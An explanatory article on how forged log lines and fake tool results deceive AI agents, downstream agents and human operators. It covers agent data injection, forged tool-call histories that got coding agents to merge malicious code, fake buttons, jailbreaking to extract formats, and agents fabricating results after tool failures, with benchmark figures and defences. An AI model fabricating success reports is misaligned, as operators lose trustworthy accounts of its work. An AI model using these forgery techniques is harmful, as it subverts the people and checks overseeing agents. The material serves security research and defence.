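# Forged success output: how false terminal and login records mislead AI agents and their operators

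## What forged success output is and whom it misleads

Forged success output is text that looks like a genuine record of a successful action, although no such record exists. A typical case is a log entry for an accepted login that nobody attempted. It is a security problem for AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent learns what has happened by reading, so if the text it reads includes a false line about a login, a payment or a finished test, it may act on an event that never took place. Other agents that use its work, and the people who supervise them, may do the same.

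### The agent loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle on which agents run. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the user's request and the developer's instructions, which include descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for example to run a shell command. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness does. The tool acts on an outside system and returns text, called the tool result. The harness adds this result to all the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives its final answer.

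The agent context is all the text that a model reads before its next step: instructions, earlier messages, tool calls and tool results. Within a task, the model has no other memory of what it did. If the context contains a request to log in followed by an acceptance, the model goes on to choose steps that would make sense if the login had happened. Saying that an agent "believes" the login happened means only that it chooses such steps.

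Choi and colleagues divide the data in a model's context into trusted data, which a tool or the agent generates by its own logic, and untrusted data, which outsiders can influence. In an email record, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service fills it in, while the subject and body are untrusted because the sender writes them. Trusted and untrusted data reach the model in one stream of characters, separated only by punctuation and tags. The model therefore has to infer provenance (where a piece of text came from and which component wrote it) largely from how the text looks.

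### Two false lines in a build log

The example from here on is an invented software company that uses two agents. The build agent compiles each proposed change to the company's product, runs the tests and writes a log. The release agent, which holds the credentials for publishing, reads that log and releases the new version to customers if everything is in order. One evening, according to two lines in the log, the login service accepted an administrator and the change received approval. The login service has no record of that login and nobody approved the change, but the release agent has only the log to go on.

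An outsider may have forged the lines. The usual route is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an agent will read so that the agent acts as the attacker wishes. Here, the proposed change could include a file that imitates login and approval records, and the build agent could mistake it for real tool output and copy it into the log. Choi and colleagues call the attack agent data injection when the planted text passes for trusted data rather than an instruction. They assume that the tools and services are not compromised and that the attacker can only post content that an agent will later retrieve, such as a comment, an email or a pull request (a proposed code change).

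*ToolJack* (2026), a research post from the security company Preamble, demonstrates a more direct method on Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application. An attacker who has already compromised the user's machine intercepts tool responses and replaces them with false ones in real time. The attacker can also invent browser tabs that exist only in the agent's context. This takes far more access than posting a comment. An attacker with that much access can already steal credentials, but the forgery also gives them control over what the agent takes to be true.

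The build agent's own model may also have written the lines, without an attacker. This is fabrication, in which a model claims a result it never obtained or an action it never performed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a test in which a file read returned only half of a table's rows. The agent added up that half and reported 32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, when the true figure was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying step silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on it. Their label "fabricated" covers any answer that asserts wrong or unsupported values, including figures calculated from a truncated table as well as invented ones. These two cases are hard to distinguish in practice, and impossible to distinguish from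 the final answer alone.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that models describe a tool's failure accurately when the tool signals it. When the tool instead returns a status of "ok" with no usable value, the model has to notice the failure itself, and it often makes up a value.

Tools can also produce false records themselves. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a historical archive of 17,807 documents. The archive numbers its documents and page scans separately, both with plain integers, and all but two of the document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. If an agent passes one of these shared numbers to the scan service as a document number, it gets back the wrong scan with "200 OK", the standard web code for success. In live use, an agent cited a document number as a scan, producing a valid-looking reference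 to the wrong item.

Errors of this kind are probably common wherever agents run long jobs. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery (2026)*, two agents tested the research apparatus for 65.5 hours before the main study began. They exposed more than a dozen cases in which a success signal referred to the wrong object. One simulation exited normally after a fatal input error. A provisioning program would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that verification had succeeded. The researchers then made it a standing rule to judge success by the artifact a job produces, whatever the signal.

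In the build example, a tool error could occur if the build agent calls the login tool and the tool reaches a test server that accepts everybody. The resulting acceptance line isn't strictly forged, because the right component wrote it after a real call. Only its content is misleading. A receipt, meaning a cryptographically authenticated record that a particular tool call ran with particular inputs and output, would expose a line that an attacker or a model had invented, but it would authenticate the test server's acceptance. The release agent reads the same two lines however they arose.

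### Who reads the record

Forged success output most directly misleads the build agent itself. Once the false record of an accepted login enters the agent's context, it remains there for every later step, and the model has no reason to request a login that appears to have already succeeded. The agent could still check by calling its login tool again.

The release agent is a downstream agent, meaning that it acts on another agent's output, log or report. It did not see the calls and may have no access to the login service. Kaynar and colleagues remark that the wrong revenue total "looks successful to a downstream consumer", and they treat it as a worse failure than a plain report that the data are unavailable. A downstream agent can recover from such a report because it knows that something is missing, but a confident wrong figure gives it no sign of a problem. Adding another model to check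 the work does not help much if that model reads the same text. Jeffries points out that a typical verifier compares the agent's answer with the tool's output, so it accepts a wrong answer when the output contains the same error.

The human operator is the last to be misled, and often sees neither the tool result nor the log. Jeffries' test agents were told that the user could not see the tool result and that they should report what the user needed to know. Many deployed assistants work in much the same way. The release agent might tell its operator only that an administrator approved the change and that the new version is live. Operators can check the login service's own records or telephone the administrator, which agents may be unable to do, but a report of success rarely gives operators a reason to check.

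### What the false belief causes

A forged login record confers no privileges. The login service has not authenticated the supposed administrator, so any call that depends on a real administrator session will fail. The harm occurs when the record's reader acts on it using privileges the reader already has. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its privileges tricks it into using them. In the example, the release agent can publish software, so a false approval is enough to get software published.

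A forged record can mislead an agent by making an action look already authorised. *Agent Against Agent (2026)* presents an automated system that searches for prompt injections and learned a strategy named False-History Forge. The attacker's text supplies an entire past exchange, in which a user asks for something, the assistant calls a tool, the call fails and the user asks for another try. The harmful call then appears to continue a workflow that somebody authorised earlier, so no new request for authorisation seems necessary. Because the forgery works by faking the user's earlier consent, it can mislead the agent even though the tool call it records failed.

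A false record can also lead an agent to skip a check. In one attack that Choi and colleagues demonstrated on coding agents, a malicious pull request contained a fake tool response, and the agent merged the request without reviewing the actual code. The build log would mislead the release agent in the same way. If the agent's instructions require an approved change, it can take the second false line as proof of approval and publish a change that nobody reviewed, while still following its instructions.

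The same lines can instead cause alarm if the operator knows that no administrator was on duty that evening, because an accepted login then looks like an intrusion. The operator might revoke credentials, halt the release and have colleagues search for a nonexistent intruder, which takes time and may interrupt services. An agent with security duties might also act on its own, locking an account or replacing keys in response to an event that did not occur. Whether the false login is trusted or treated as a threat depends on who reads it and what that reader already expects.

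The falsehood can end up in a report even if nobody acts on it. The release agent writes in its summary that an administrator logged in and approved the change. An auditor who finds both the summary and the build log weeks later may count them as two pieces of evidence, although the summary was based only on the log.

### Fake login screens, forged log entries and a fictional bookshop

Deception about logins is much older than AI agents. In login spoofing, a program displays a copy of the operating system's login screen and gives the attacker any name and password typed into it. Users can't detect a good copy by looking closely, so they needed another way to know that the screen was real. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s, introduced the term "trusted path" for a channel that gives users confidence that they are communicating with the component they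 intended to reach. Windows NT provided one through the key combination Ctrl-Alt-Delete. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can detect that combination, so a user who presses it first can rely on the login screen that follows, unless the attacker has altered the kernel. Forged success output reports a false outcome rather than stealing a password, but both deceptions work because appearance is weak evidence.

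Log forging is closer to the build example. Many programs write each event on its own line and include text that a user supplied, such as the name typed at a login prompt. A user who puts a line break in that name can make the rest of it appear as a separate entry, such as somebody else's successful login. Programmers prevent this by escaping line breaks, which means writing them in a form that the log format does not treat as a new line. Choi and colleagues found that this kind of fix works poorly for language models. A model reads by likelihood, so it may treat an escaped or slightly wrong separator as a real one, while a conventional parser recognises only exact separators.

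*Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents* (Pilkey, 2023) describes an early demonstration of an attack on an agent by the security company WithSecure. Donato Capitella, a researcher there, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to build a chatbot for a fictional online bookshop. In each round, the model wrote a thought, and the software checked whether the thought called for a tool and returned the result of any tool call as an observation for the next round. The chatbot could look up a customer's orders and grant refunds, which the shop allowed only for orders that had not arrived within two weeks.

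Capitella, playing the customer, put false order dates in his messages so that the agent mistook them for information it had already retrieved from the shop's system. The agent then processed refunds for orders that did not qualify. It applied the refund policy correctly, but to dates he had made up, so he did not need to argue with the policy or tell the agent to ignore it. This was a proof of concept on an invented shop, and Pilkey gives no success rate, so it shows that the deception is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works. One countermeasure Pilkey lists is to treat the model as untrusted and keep control of decisions outside it. In the bookshop, a few lines of ordinary code that compared the real delivery date with the two-week limit would have blocked the refunds.

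Researchers have since named and classified the technique. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy of 34 techniques in six classes, based on the ways injected text can subvert a model. One class, Structural Spoofing, contains five techniques that falsify the apparent source of a text. Among them is Counterfeit Tool Results, which covers text that imitates a tool's return value, a status or error message, or a block from an authoritative retrieved source. Its definition explicitly includes fake log output. The boundary with neighbouring classes depends on the form of the text. An attacker who claims in ordinary prose to be an administrator is using Social Engineering, but the same claim formatted as a tool result is Structural Spoofing.

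Damianakis and Psounis found Structural Spoofing in 35% of the attack templates they labelled from curated benchmarks, and in 76% of a sample from a public competition where entrants could adapt to live defences. Both figures also count fake role labels and invented conversation turns, so they do not show how often attackers forge tool results. They do suggest that people attacking a defended system fake the source of their text more often than standard benchmarks reflect.

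The two lines in the build log only partly fit the PIAtlas taxonomy. PIAtlas classifies text written by attackers, so it excludes a model's fabrications and a tool's mistakes. It also assumes that every injection gives the model an instruction, and these lines give none. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, tool outputs and messages from other agents have no authority to issue instructions. A release agent that followed this rule perfectly would refuse any instruction in the log, but it would still read there that the change had been approved.

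## Why a success message cannot vouch for itself

Choi and colleagues use notation to distinguish an injected instruction from injected data. They write $I$ for the instructions and $D = (D_T, D_U)$ for the agent data, where $D_T$ is trusted and $D_U$ is untrusted. A call to the model, $LLM(I, D)$, returns the next tool calls or the final answer. The attacker can add text, $D_A$, only to the untrusted part, which then becomes $D_U \| D_A$, where the two bars mean that $D_A$ sits inside $D_U$.

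When an attacker succeeds in injecting an instruction,

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

The model gives almost the same output as if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions. When the attacker succeeds in injecting data,

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

The output is almost the same as if a trusted tool had produced the attacker's text. In both cases the attacker plants text in an untrusted field, and the two attacks differ only in which part of the context the model mistakes that text for.

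In the build example, $I$ is the order to release approved changes, $D_T$ includes the genuine records of the login service, $D_U$ is the content of the proposed change, and $D_A$ is the pair of false lines. The release agent never departs from $I$. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that persist across several queries, illustrates the same point with a bank transfer in which the agent can follow exactly the steps the user intended and still send the money to an account an attacker chose. A guard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would detect no mismatch in either case.

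An ordinary file can contain a forged tool message. One test in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) replaces a file's contents with an error message to make the agent think its file tool is broken. If the tool returns file contents as bare text, an error message stored in the file looks exactly like one from the tool.

### Why escaping protects a parser but not a model

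Escaping untrusted input is standard advice for ordinary logs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) both tell programmers to clean such input before logging it.

This works because the software that reads such data follows fixed rules. In JSON, a common format for tool results, quotation marks enclose each text value, and a backslash before a quotation mark means that the mark is part of the text. An attacker might write an email whose body imitates a second email from somebody else. If the mail tool puts a backslash before each quotation mark in that body, a JSON parser will read the imitation as part of the first email's body.

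A language model has no such rule built in. It computes the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and it has learned to estimate where one record stops and another starts. The same escaped text can lead it to respond as if there were two emails. Choi and colleagues call the attacker's characters probabilistic delimiters, meaning characters that the tool treats as plain text but the model may treat as structure. Training probably contributes to the problem, since genuine data often contain whole records nested inside a text field, where escaped marks do separate items.

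A forgery's success depends surprisingly little on which character it uses. When GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, read JSON records, forgeries worked about as often with curly quotation marks (43%) or dollar signs (39%) as with escaped quotation marks (42%). A programmer therefore cannot stop them by neutralising a few dangerous characters. Choi and colleagues instead tried removing a broad range of characters, including ones that web addresses and file paths need. The attacks mostly stopped, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions about the same JSON data fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

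The build log is an even worse case because the build agent, itself a language model, writes it in its own words. If the agent mistakes the imitation records for real ones, it writes them out as new, correctly formed entries. Those entries contain no escaped characters for anyone to notice, and even a perfect parser would accept them.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form could run as a command. Parameterised queries fixed it by sending the command and the values to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models are "inherently confusable" and may never have as complete a fix, because they only ever predict the next token. His argument is about separating instructions from data, but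 separating trusted from untrusted data is, if anything, harder. Commands at least tend to read differently from records, but a false login record has the same form as a true one.

### Recovering the origin from the text

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) generalize this point in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. They consider a system in which trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model in a single stream, and the model has only the content of that stream and its own computation to tell them apart. Their theorem is that an attacker can then always find some text that the model will treat as a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. This is because the attacker can copy any feature of the text that the model relies on, such as a label, tone or layout. A second model that reads the same stream as a guard has the same weakness.

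Their proof is only a sketch and concerns commands, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the forged text being a command, so it should also hold for a forged tool result. The remedy they describe is to tag each passage with its origin, using a tag that an attacker's content cannot forge and that a component outside the model verifies. They compare this with a processor, which looks up the permissions set for a region of memory instead of guessing from the bytes whether the region contains a program.

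A second theorem puts a number on the difficulty. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representation of it, which they call $Z$. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{Z|\text{trusted}}, P_{Z|\text{untrusted}})\big).$$

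TV is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The best possible judge of which distribution a sample came from is wrong 5% of the time at a distance of 0.9, and half the time at a distance of 0. A reader faces a distance of 0 when a log line is identical to a genuine one and appears where a genuine one would.

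The formula is standard statistics, so the result depends on whether the distributions really overlap. For single words they do, since "approved" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. But the representations that matter for identifying a word's origin also take the surrounding text into account, and for those Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. They defend this by citing attacks that already work on existing models. That defense is reasonable, but it makes the impossibility partly an empirical claim.

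Their security standard is also too weak to protect against forged records. It requires decisions such as tool authorisation to stay the same when someone only re-encodes a text, for example by adding meaningless characters, but it lets them depend on what the text means. A false approval in plain words changes the meaning, so a model could meet the standard and still publish the unreviewed change.

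Pant and colleagues exclude systems that are built to keep trusted and untrusted material apart, and researchers are now trying to build such systems. *LTBD* (2026) adds four tokens that mark where the trusted instruction and the external content begin and end. It trains these tokens, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, because marking a boundary does not ensure that a model will follow it. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) uses the fact that the application already has a record of where each piece of text came from. The application labels each piece by origin, and a modified model uses the label to limit how far that piece can influence the output.

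Neither design would obviously help the release agent. Both treat all external content alike, so the whole build log, including the real test results and the false approval, would correctly carry the same label. To separate them, each line would need a label identifying its true author when it was written, and that label would have to remain when the build agent copied the line.

### How models judge who wrote a passage

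These arguments don't show which cues a model actually uses. Chat models receive text in sections, with special tags marking each as coming from the system, the user, the assistant, the assistant's private reasoning or a tool. A model should treat text in a tool section as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside models to find out whether a model keeps track of these tags or goes by how the text sounds.

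In ordinary conversations, user text both carries user tags and sounds like a user, so the effect of the tags can't be separated from the effect of the style. The researchers therefore wrapped neutral passages from web collections in each of the five kinds of tag in turn. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to identify the tag. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

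They applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to each passage's original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

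Removing the tags or adding false ones changed little. The model's old reasoning, when tagged as user text, scored only 2% as user text, so style outweighs tags when the two conflict. A probe that had learned only tags was responding to style, so the model must represent the two in much the same way.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the test on four open-weight models, using 200 conversations and putting everything in tool tags. User-written text still registered as user text at 76–88%, and as tool text at less than 20%. Text in the assistant's style registered as assistant text even more strongly, at 85–98%. Cues other than style also had an effect. A plain statement that a passage came from the user made it register more strongly as user text, and text near the start of the context registered as system instructions even without tags.

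The internal scores also predicted the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 trials, Ye and colleagues hid the same harmful command in web pages with different wording around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. The relationship remained after they accounted for the role stated in the surrounding words.

This explains one kind of forged success output well. When a comment imitates an entire past exchange, its tag identifies it as retrieved content but its style suggests a user, an assistant and a tool, and this evidence suggests that the model goes by the style. The finding is less helpful for the two lines in the build log. A tool returned the log and the lines sound like tool output, so the tag and the style agree, and even a model that identified every role correctly would still be misled.

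The high scores for assistant text suggest a further risk. Ye and colleagues had each model write the assistant's replies, so each model represented its own writing as assistant text even when it was inside tool tags. If the build agent and the release agent run on the same model, the release agent may represent parts of the log as its own earlier words. This is only an inference, because the study did not test logs. The probes also covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may track tags better.

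### A worked example

Probability theory shows why even a perfect reader would have the same problem. Suppose that before anyone looked at the log, there was a 5% chance that an unauthorised login had succeeded that evening. A successful login prints the acceptance line 99% of the time, and if there was no login, an attacker always prints the line. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

In 10,000 such evenings, 500 have a real login and 495 of those produce the line. The other 9,500 have no login, and all of them produce the line as well. The operator therefore sees 9,995 lines, of which 495 are genuine:

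$$P(\text{login} \mid \text{line}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0495.$$

The probability of a login was 5% before the operator saw the line and is still about 5%. If false lines appeared on only 1% of the evenings without a login, the same line would raise the probability to about 84%. The wording would be identical in both situations, so the operator can't judge from the line alone how strong the evidence is. Its strength depends on how easily somebody could have produced the line without a login.

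Suppose the operator then runs a read-back check, a fresh query to the login service to see whether the session exists. The check confirms 99% of real logins and wrongly confirms 1% of false ones. It therefore confirms about 490 of the 495 genuine lines and 95 of the 9,500 false ones, so a confirmed login is real in 490 cases out of 585, or about 84%. If a second check of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first, also confirmed the login, the figure would rise above 99%.

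The calculation assumes that the line and the check are conditionally independent: given whether a login took place, whatever produced the line does not affect the result of the check. This assumption fails if the check reads the same log or a copy of it. It also fails if an attacker intercepts tool responses on the user's machine, as Preamble did with Claude Desktop, because the attacker can then forge the check's result too. It can fail even without an attacker. If the build agent's login tool reaches a test server that accepts everyone, a check through the same tool reaches the same server.

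Even a small dependence greatly weakens the check. The next table varies only how often the attacker can also make the check confirm a login on evenings when there was none.

| Evenings without a login on which the attacker also controls the check | Probability of a real login after the line and a confirmation |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 50% | 9% |
| All | 5% |

### The cost of doubting everything

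An agent that doubted every success message would be a poor agent, because most success messages are genuine and most tool calls take place where nobody is forging anything. Suppose a routine login works 98% of the time, and the tool prints a false acceptance in 1% of the failures. After an acceptance line, the probability that the login is real is about 99.98%. A read-back check can add almost nothing to that, and it requires another call.

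Checking can also make things worse. In 10,000 routine logins of this kind, the agent sees 9,702 genuine acceptances and two false ones. A check that fails to confirm 1% of real logins raises about 99 alarms, and 97 of them are wrong. An agent that retries after an alarm will therefore nearly always repeat an action that has already succeeded, which hardly matters for a login but means paying twice if the action is a payment.

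Ye and colleagues raise a related objection to training models to be suspicious. A model that cannot tell forged reasoning from its own can resist the forgery only by trusting its own reasoning less too. By the same logic, a model that cannot tell forged tool results from real ones can become more sceptical of forgeries only by trusting its tools less, and an agent that won't rely on its tools is of little use.

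It makes more sense to check only when an outsider could have written the message and acting on a false one would be hard to undo. The approval in the build log meets both conditions, while the exit message of a local file copy usually meets neither. David C recommends lowering a model's privileges to those of any party whose material it processes, which avoids having to judge the text at all. A release agent that had just read a stranger's proposed change would then be unable to publish anything, however it interpreted the log, and so couldn't do the job the company built it for.

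This theory cannot show how often real models are fooled. Bhattarai and Vu explicitly do not claim that every deployment will be compromised or that training never helps. No one has measured the distance in Pant and colleagues' formula for any deployed model, and the 5% in the worked example is made up. The theorem holds whether a model falls for one forgery in a million or one in two.

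## Experiments with an attacker: forged tool results

Choi and colleagues measured how often forged data deceives current models. They first put a false record inside a single tool result and asked a model about it, then had an agent carry out whole tasks with false records in its data. They also attacked commercial products, in one case with a forged record of the agent's own earlier work.

### False records in a single tool result

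The first benchmark has 157 test cases in seven categories. Six use JSON: emails, calendar events, stored files, reviews of academic papers, and both issues and comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The seventh uses web pages, which a browsing agent reads as a numbered list of buttons, links and text. Most of the JSON came from real services, with personal details removed. The researchers wrote the paper reviews and the web pages.

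The questions are simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar holds. The attacker controls one untrusted field, such as the text of a comment, and uses it to imitate another record. On a web page, the attacker imitates a button and gives it the same number as a real one. The attack succeeds if the model answers with the attacker's data.

| Model | Success rate on JSON | Success rate on web pages |
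|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The researchers probably built attacks on only some of the 157 cases and used all of them as harmless questions. Every JSON rate matches a whole number of successes out of 67, and every web rate matches a whole number out of 15. If so, the best and worst models on JSON differ by only eight successful attacks, which is too few to rank the models. On web pages, 33.3% would mean five successes in 15 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The difference between five successes and 15 successes is still too large to be chance.

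Web pages are an easier target than JSON because the agents that read them don't escape the punctuation, so an attacker can copy it exactly. When Choi and colleagues used the wrong brackets against GPT-5.2, the attack's success rate on web pages fell from 100% to between 20% and 53%. On JSON, the choice of character made little difference.

Completeness did matter on JSON. A fake record with all its parts in order succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, depending on the model, while loose fake fields that did not form a valid record succeeded only 11.8–20.0% of the time. Models apparently respond more to the structure of a whole entry than to any particular mark. For the build log, this suggests that a stray sentence about an accepted login would be much less effective than an entry with the time, account name and result where the login service puts them.

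### False records in a working agent

The second benchmark by Choi and colleagues tests an agent carrying out tasks, rather than a model answering a question about one tool result. It extends AgentDojo, a public test from 2024 in which an agent does office chores in simulated email, file storage, workplace chat, banking and travel services. They kept 96 of its tasks, converted the tool results to JSON and added 108 data attacks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 and had no defence beyond the model's own training. Without an attack, it completed 86.5% of the tasks.

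The data attacks succeeded in 53 of 108 cases (49.1%), while AgentDojo's own attacks, which inject instructions, succeeded in 2 of 935 (0.2%). The researchers judged success from the agent's tool calls, its final answer and the state of the simulated services afterwards, so the 49.1% includes wrong actions as well as wrong statements.

The comparison somewhat favours the data attacks, because the researchers wrote them for this study. The instruction attacks come from a well-known benchmark, and developers have had since 2024 to train their models against attacks like them. New instructions written to target GPT-5.2 might well succeed more than 0.2% of the time. But the result does show that whatever made GPT-5.2 so good at ignoring planted commands did not make it good at spotting planted facts. A fake transaction in a bank statement contains no command, so an agent asked for the total includes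 the transaction in the sum.

The average also covers an uneven mix of tasks. Of the 108 attacks, 55 involved emails, files and calendars, and only nine involved banking. A company could therefore learn little from the average about how its payment agent would fare.

All 108 attacks forge data records, such as an email attributed to someone who didn't send it. The 157 cases in the first benchmark do the same, except for the web pages with fake buttons. Neither benchmark includes a forged record of the agent's own tool calls.

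### A code review that never took place

Choi and colleagues separately demonstrated that kind of forgery on the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google). In normal use, a developer asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looks good. The agent calls one tool to read the description, which the contributor wrote. It then calls a second tool to read the proposed code, and decides on that basis whether to merge.

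The attacker submits a pull request containing malicious code. Its description imitates the second step, with what looks like a call to the code-reading tool followed by a result that shows a harmless change. When the agent reads the description, its context holds one real tool call, but the model continues as if there had been two. It doesn't request the code because the code already appears to be in its context. It reviews the harmless change and moves to merge the pull request with the malicious code.

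In the test on Claude Code, the forged result showed a sensible fix to a login page that hid the password as the user typed it. The real change inserted a script that would run in visitors' browsers. The agent actually looked up a related issue, then concluded that the pull request looked good, summarised the fix that existed only in the description, and issued the merge command. By default, all three agents ask the developer before they run a command, so the merge also needed a person's approval.

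The coding agent's harness had run only one tool call, so an accurate history existed outside the model's context. In the build example, the release agent's harness has no such history of what happened at the login service.

This attack has no measured success rate. Choi and colleagues show that it worked on three products, but they don't say how many attempts it took, and the same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The 49.1% comes from simpler forgeries of data records, so it can't be used as an estimate for this attack. Imitating a tool call might be harder, because the attacker has to reproduce more structure, or it might be more effective, because the model has been trained to rely on that structure.

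An attacker also has to know the format. For emails or comments this is often easy, since many agents display their tool output or run open-source tools that anyone can read. The markers around a tool call are harder to find because the vendor's server adds them. Choi and colleagues obtained them by jailbreaking the models, using conversation to get them to disclose what they should withhold. Lead author Woohyuk Choi says in The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort. He adds that a company's small and large models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever is easier to jailbreak.

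Other demonstrations forged smaller details. In one, a product review imitated a "Read More" button but carried the identifying number of the real "Buy Now" button, which led three browsing agents to click "Buy Now". The attack failed on a fourth agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers. In another, the user asked the three coding agents to apply a fix from the project's maintainer, and a GitHub comment with a false author line led them to treat a stranger's command as that fix.

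### Responses from the vendors

Choi and colleagues reported the attacks to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but the makers of Nanobrowser, an open-source browsing agent, had not replied. In July 2026 Choi told The Hacker News that all three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

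The same companies have released mitigations for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The mitigations addressed other weaknesses, such as a way around Gemini CLI's limits on which commands it may run.

Vendors can fix the problem more easily when ordinary code accepts the forgery. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes agent software that accepted forged requests for tool calls, in some cases without running the model. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) software, a logged-in user could add a block to a message that looked like the model's request for a tool, and the harness would run the tool. AWS now rejects such blocks when they come from a user, and Google and Vercel have fixed similar flaws. AWS's rule works because the server can check who sent the block. A rule about who sent the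 tool result would not stop the forged code review, because the false history is inside a description that the tool was right to return.

All six models in the benchmarks date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on later ones, so it is unknown whether the rates have fallen. Newer models can still be misled by other kinds of planted text. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* reports that hidden instructions in a code library led Claude Code and Codex, using Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to run malicious code.

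### Agents with compromised tools

Whereas Choi and colleagues assume that the tools work properly and pass on a stranger's text, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, assume that the attacker can influence or change what the tools return, as Preamble did on a compromised computer. Their test software, POTEMKIN, sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses before the agent receives them. It can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools, and it answers from saved data so that every agent sees the same false environment. An agent could make up to ten tool calls per task and had no second source to check against. The main study included more than 11,000 runs on five models from 2024.

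In one series of tests, the agent retrieved ten passages and judged whether a claim was true. The attacker had written one, three or five of the ten. Zhan and colleagues measured the drift rate,

$$DR = P(r \neq y \mid r \neq \bot),$$

where $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ is the truth and $\bot$ means that the agent declined to give a verdict. In words, it is the share of wrong verdicts among the verdicts given. Since it leaves out the runs in which the agent declined, a cautious agent can have a high drift rate and still make few errors overall.

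With no false passages, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time on average. That rose to 40.2% when one passage in ten was false, 55.8% when three were, and 57.9% when five were. Most of the attacker's gain therefore came from the first false passage, and going from three to five added only 2.1 percentage points.

Style also had an effect. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled agents most often (54.8%), ahead of formal ones full of citations (42.4%) and vague, gossipy ones (36.9%). Log lines and status messages are also very neutral, so forged success output may mislead agents for the same reason, although Zhan and colleagues did not test logs. They also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious, but the percentages for each model imply that this finding is based on only ten errors against five.

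The other series comes closer to forged success output. The agent looked up academic papers and followed their references through a collection of 9,878 real papers. The attacker had added invented papers that cited each other in a circle. Looking up an invented paper returned a well-formed record, so the call seemed to have worked. Zhan and colleagues counted how often an agent entered such a loop. The four agents that used their tools regularly then spent 45% to 73% of their lookups on invented papers.

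They later repeated both tests on five newer models, with about 100 scenarios for each. Four of these models have a predecessor in the first group. The drift rates below are for the case where five of the ten passages were false.

| Older and newer model | Drift rate, older | Drift rate, newer | Entered a loop, older | Entered a loop, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 58.0% | 39.1% | 94.6% | 51.1% |
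| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 26.3% | 25.3% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.2% | 52.4% | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 | 76.2% | 46.5% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

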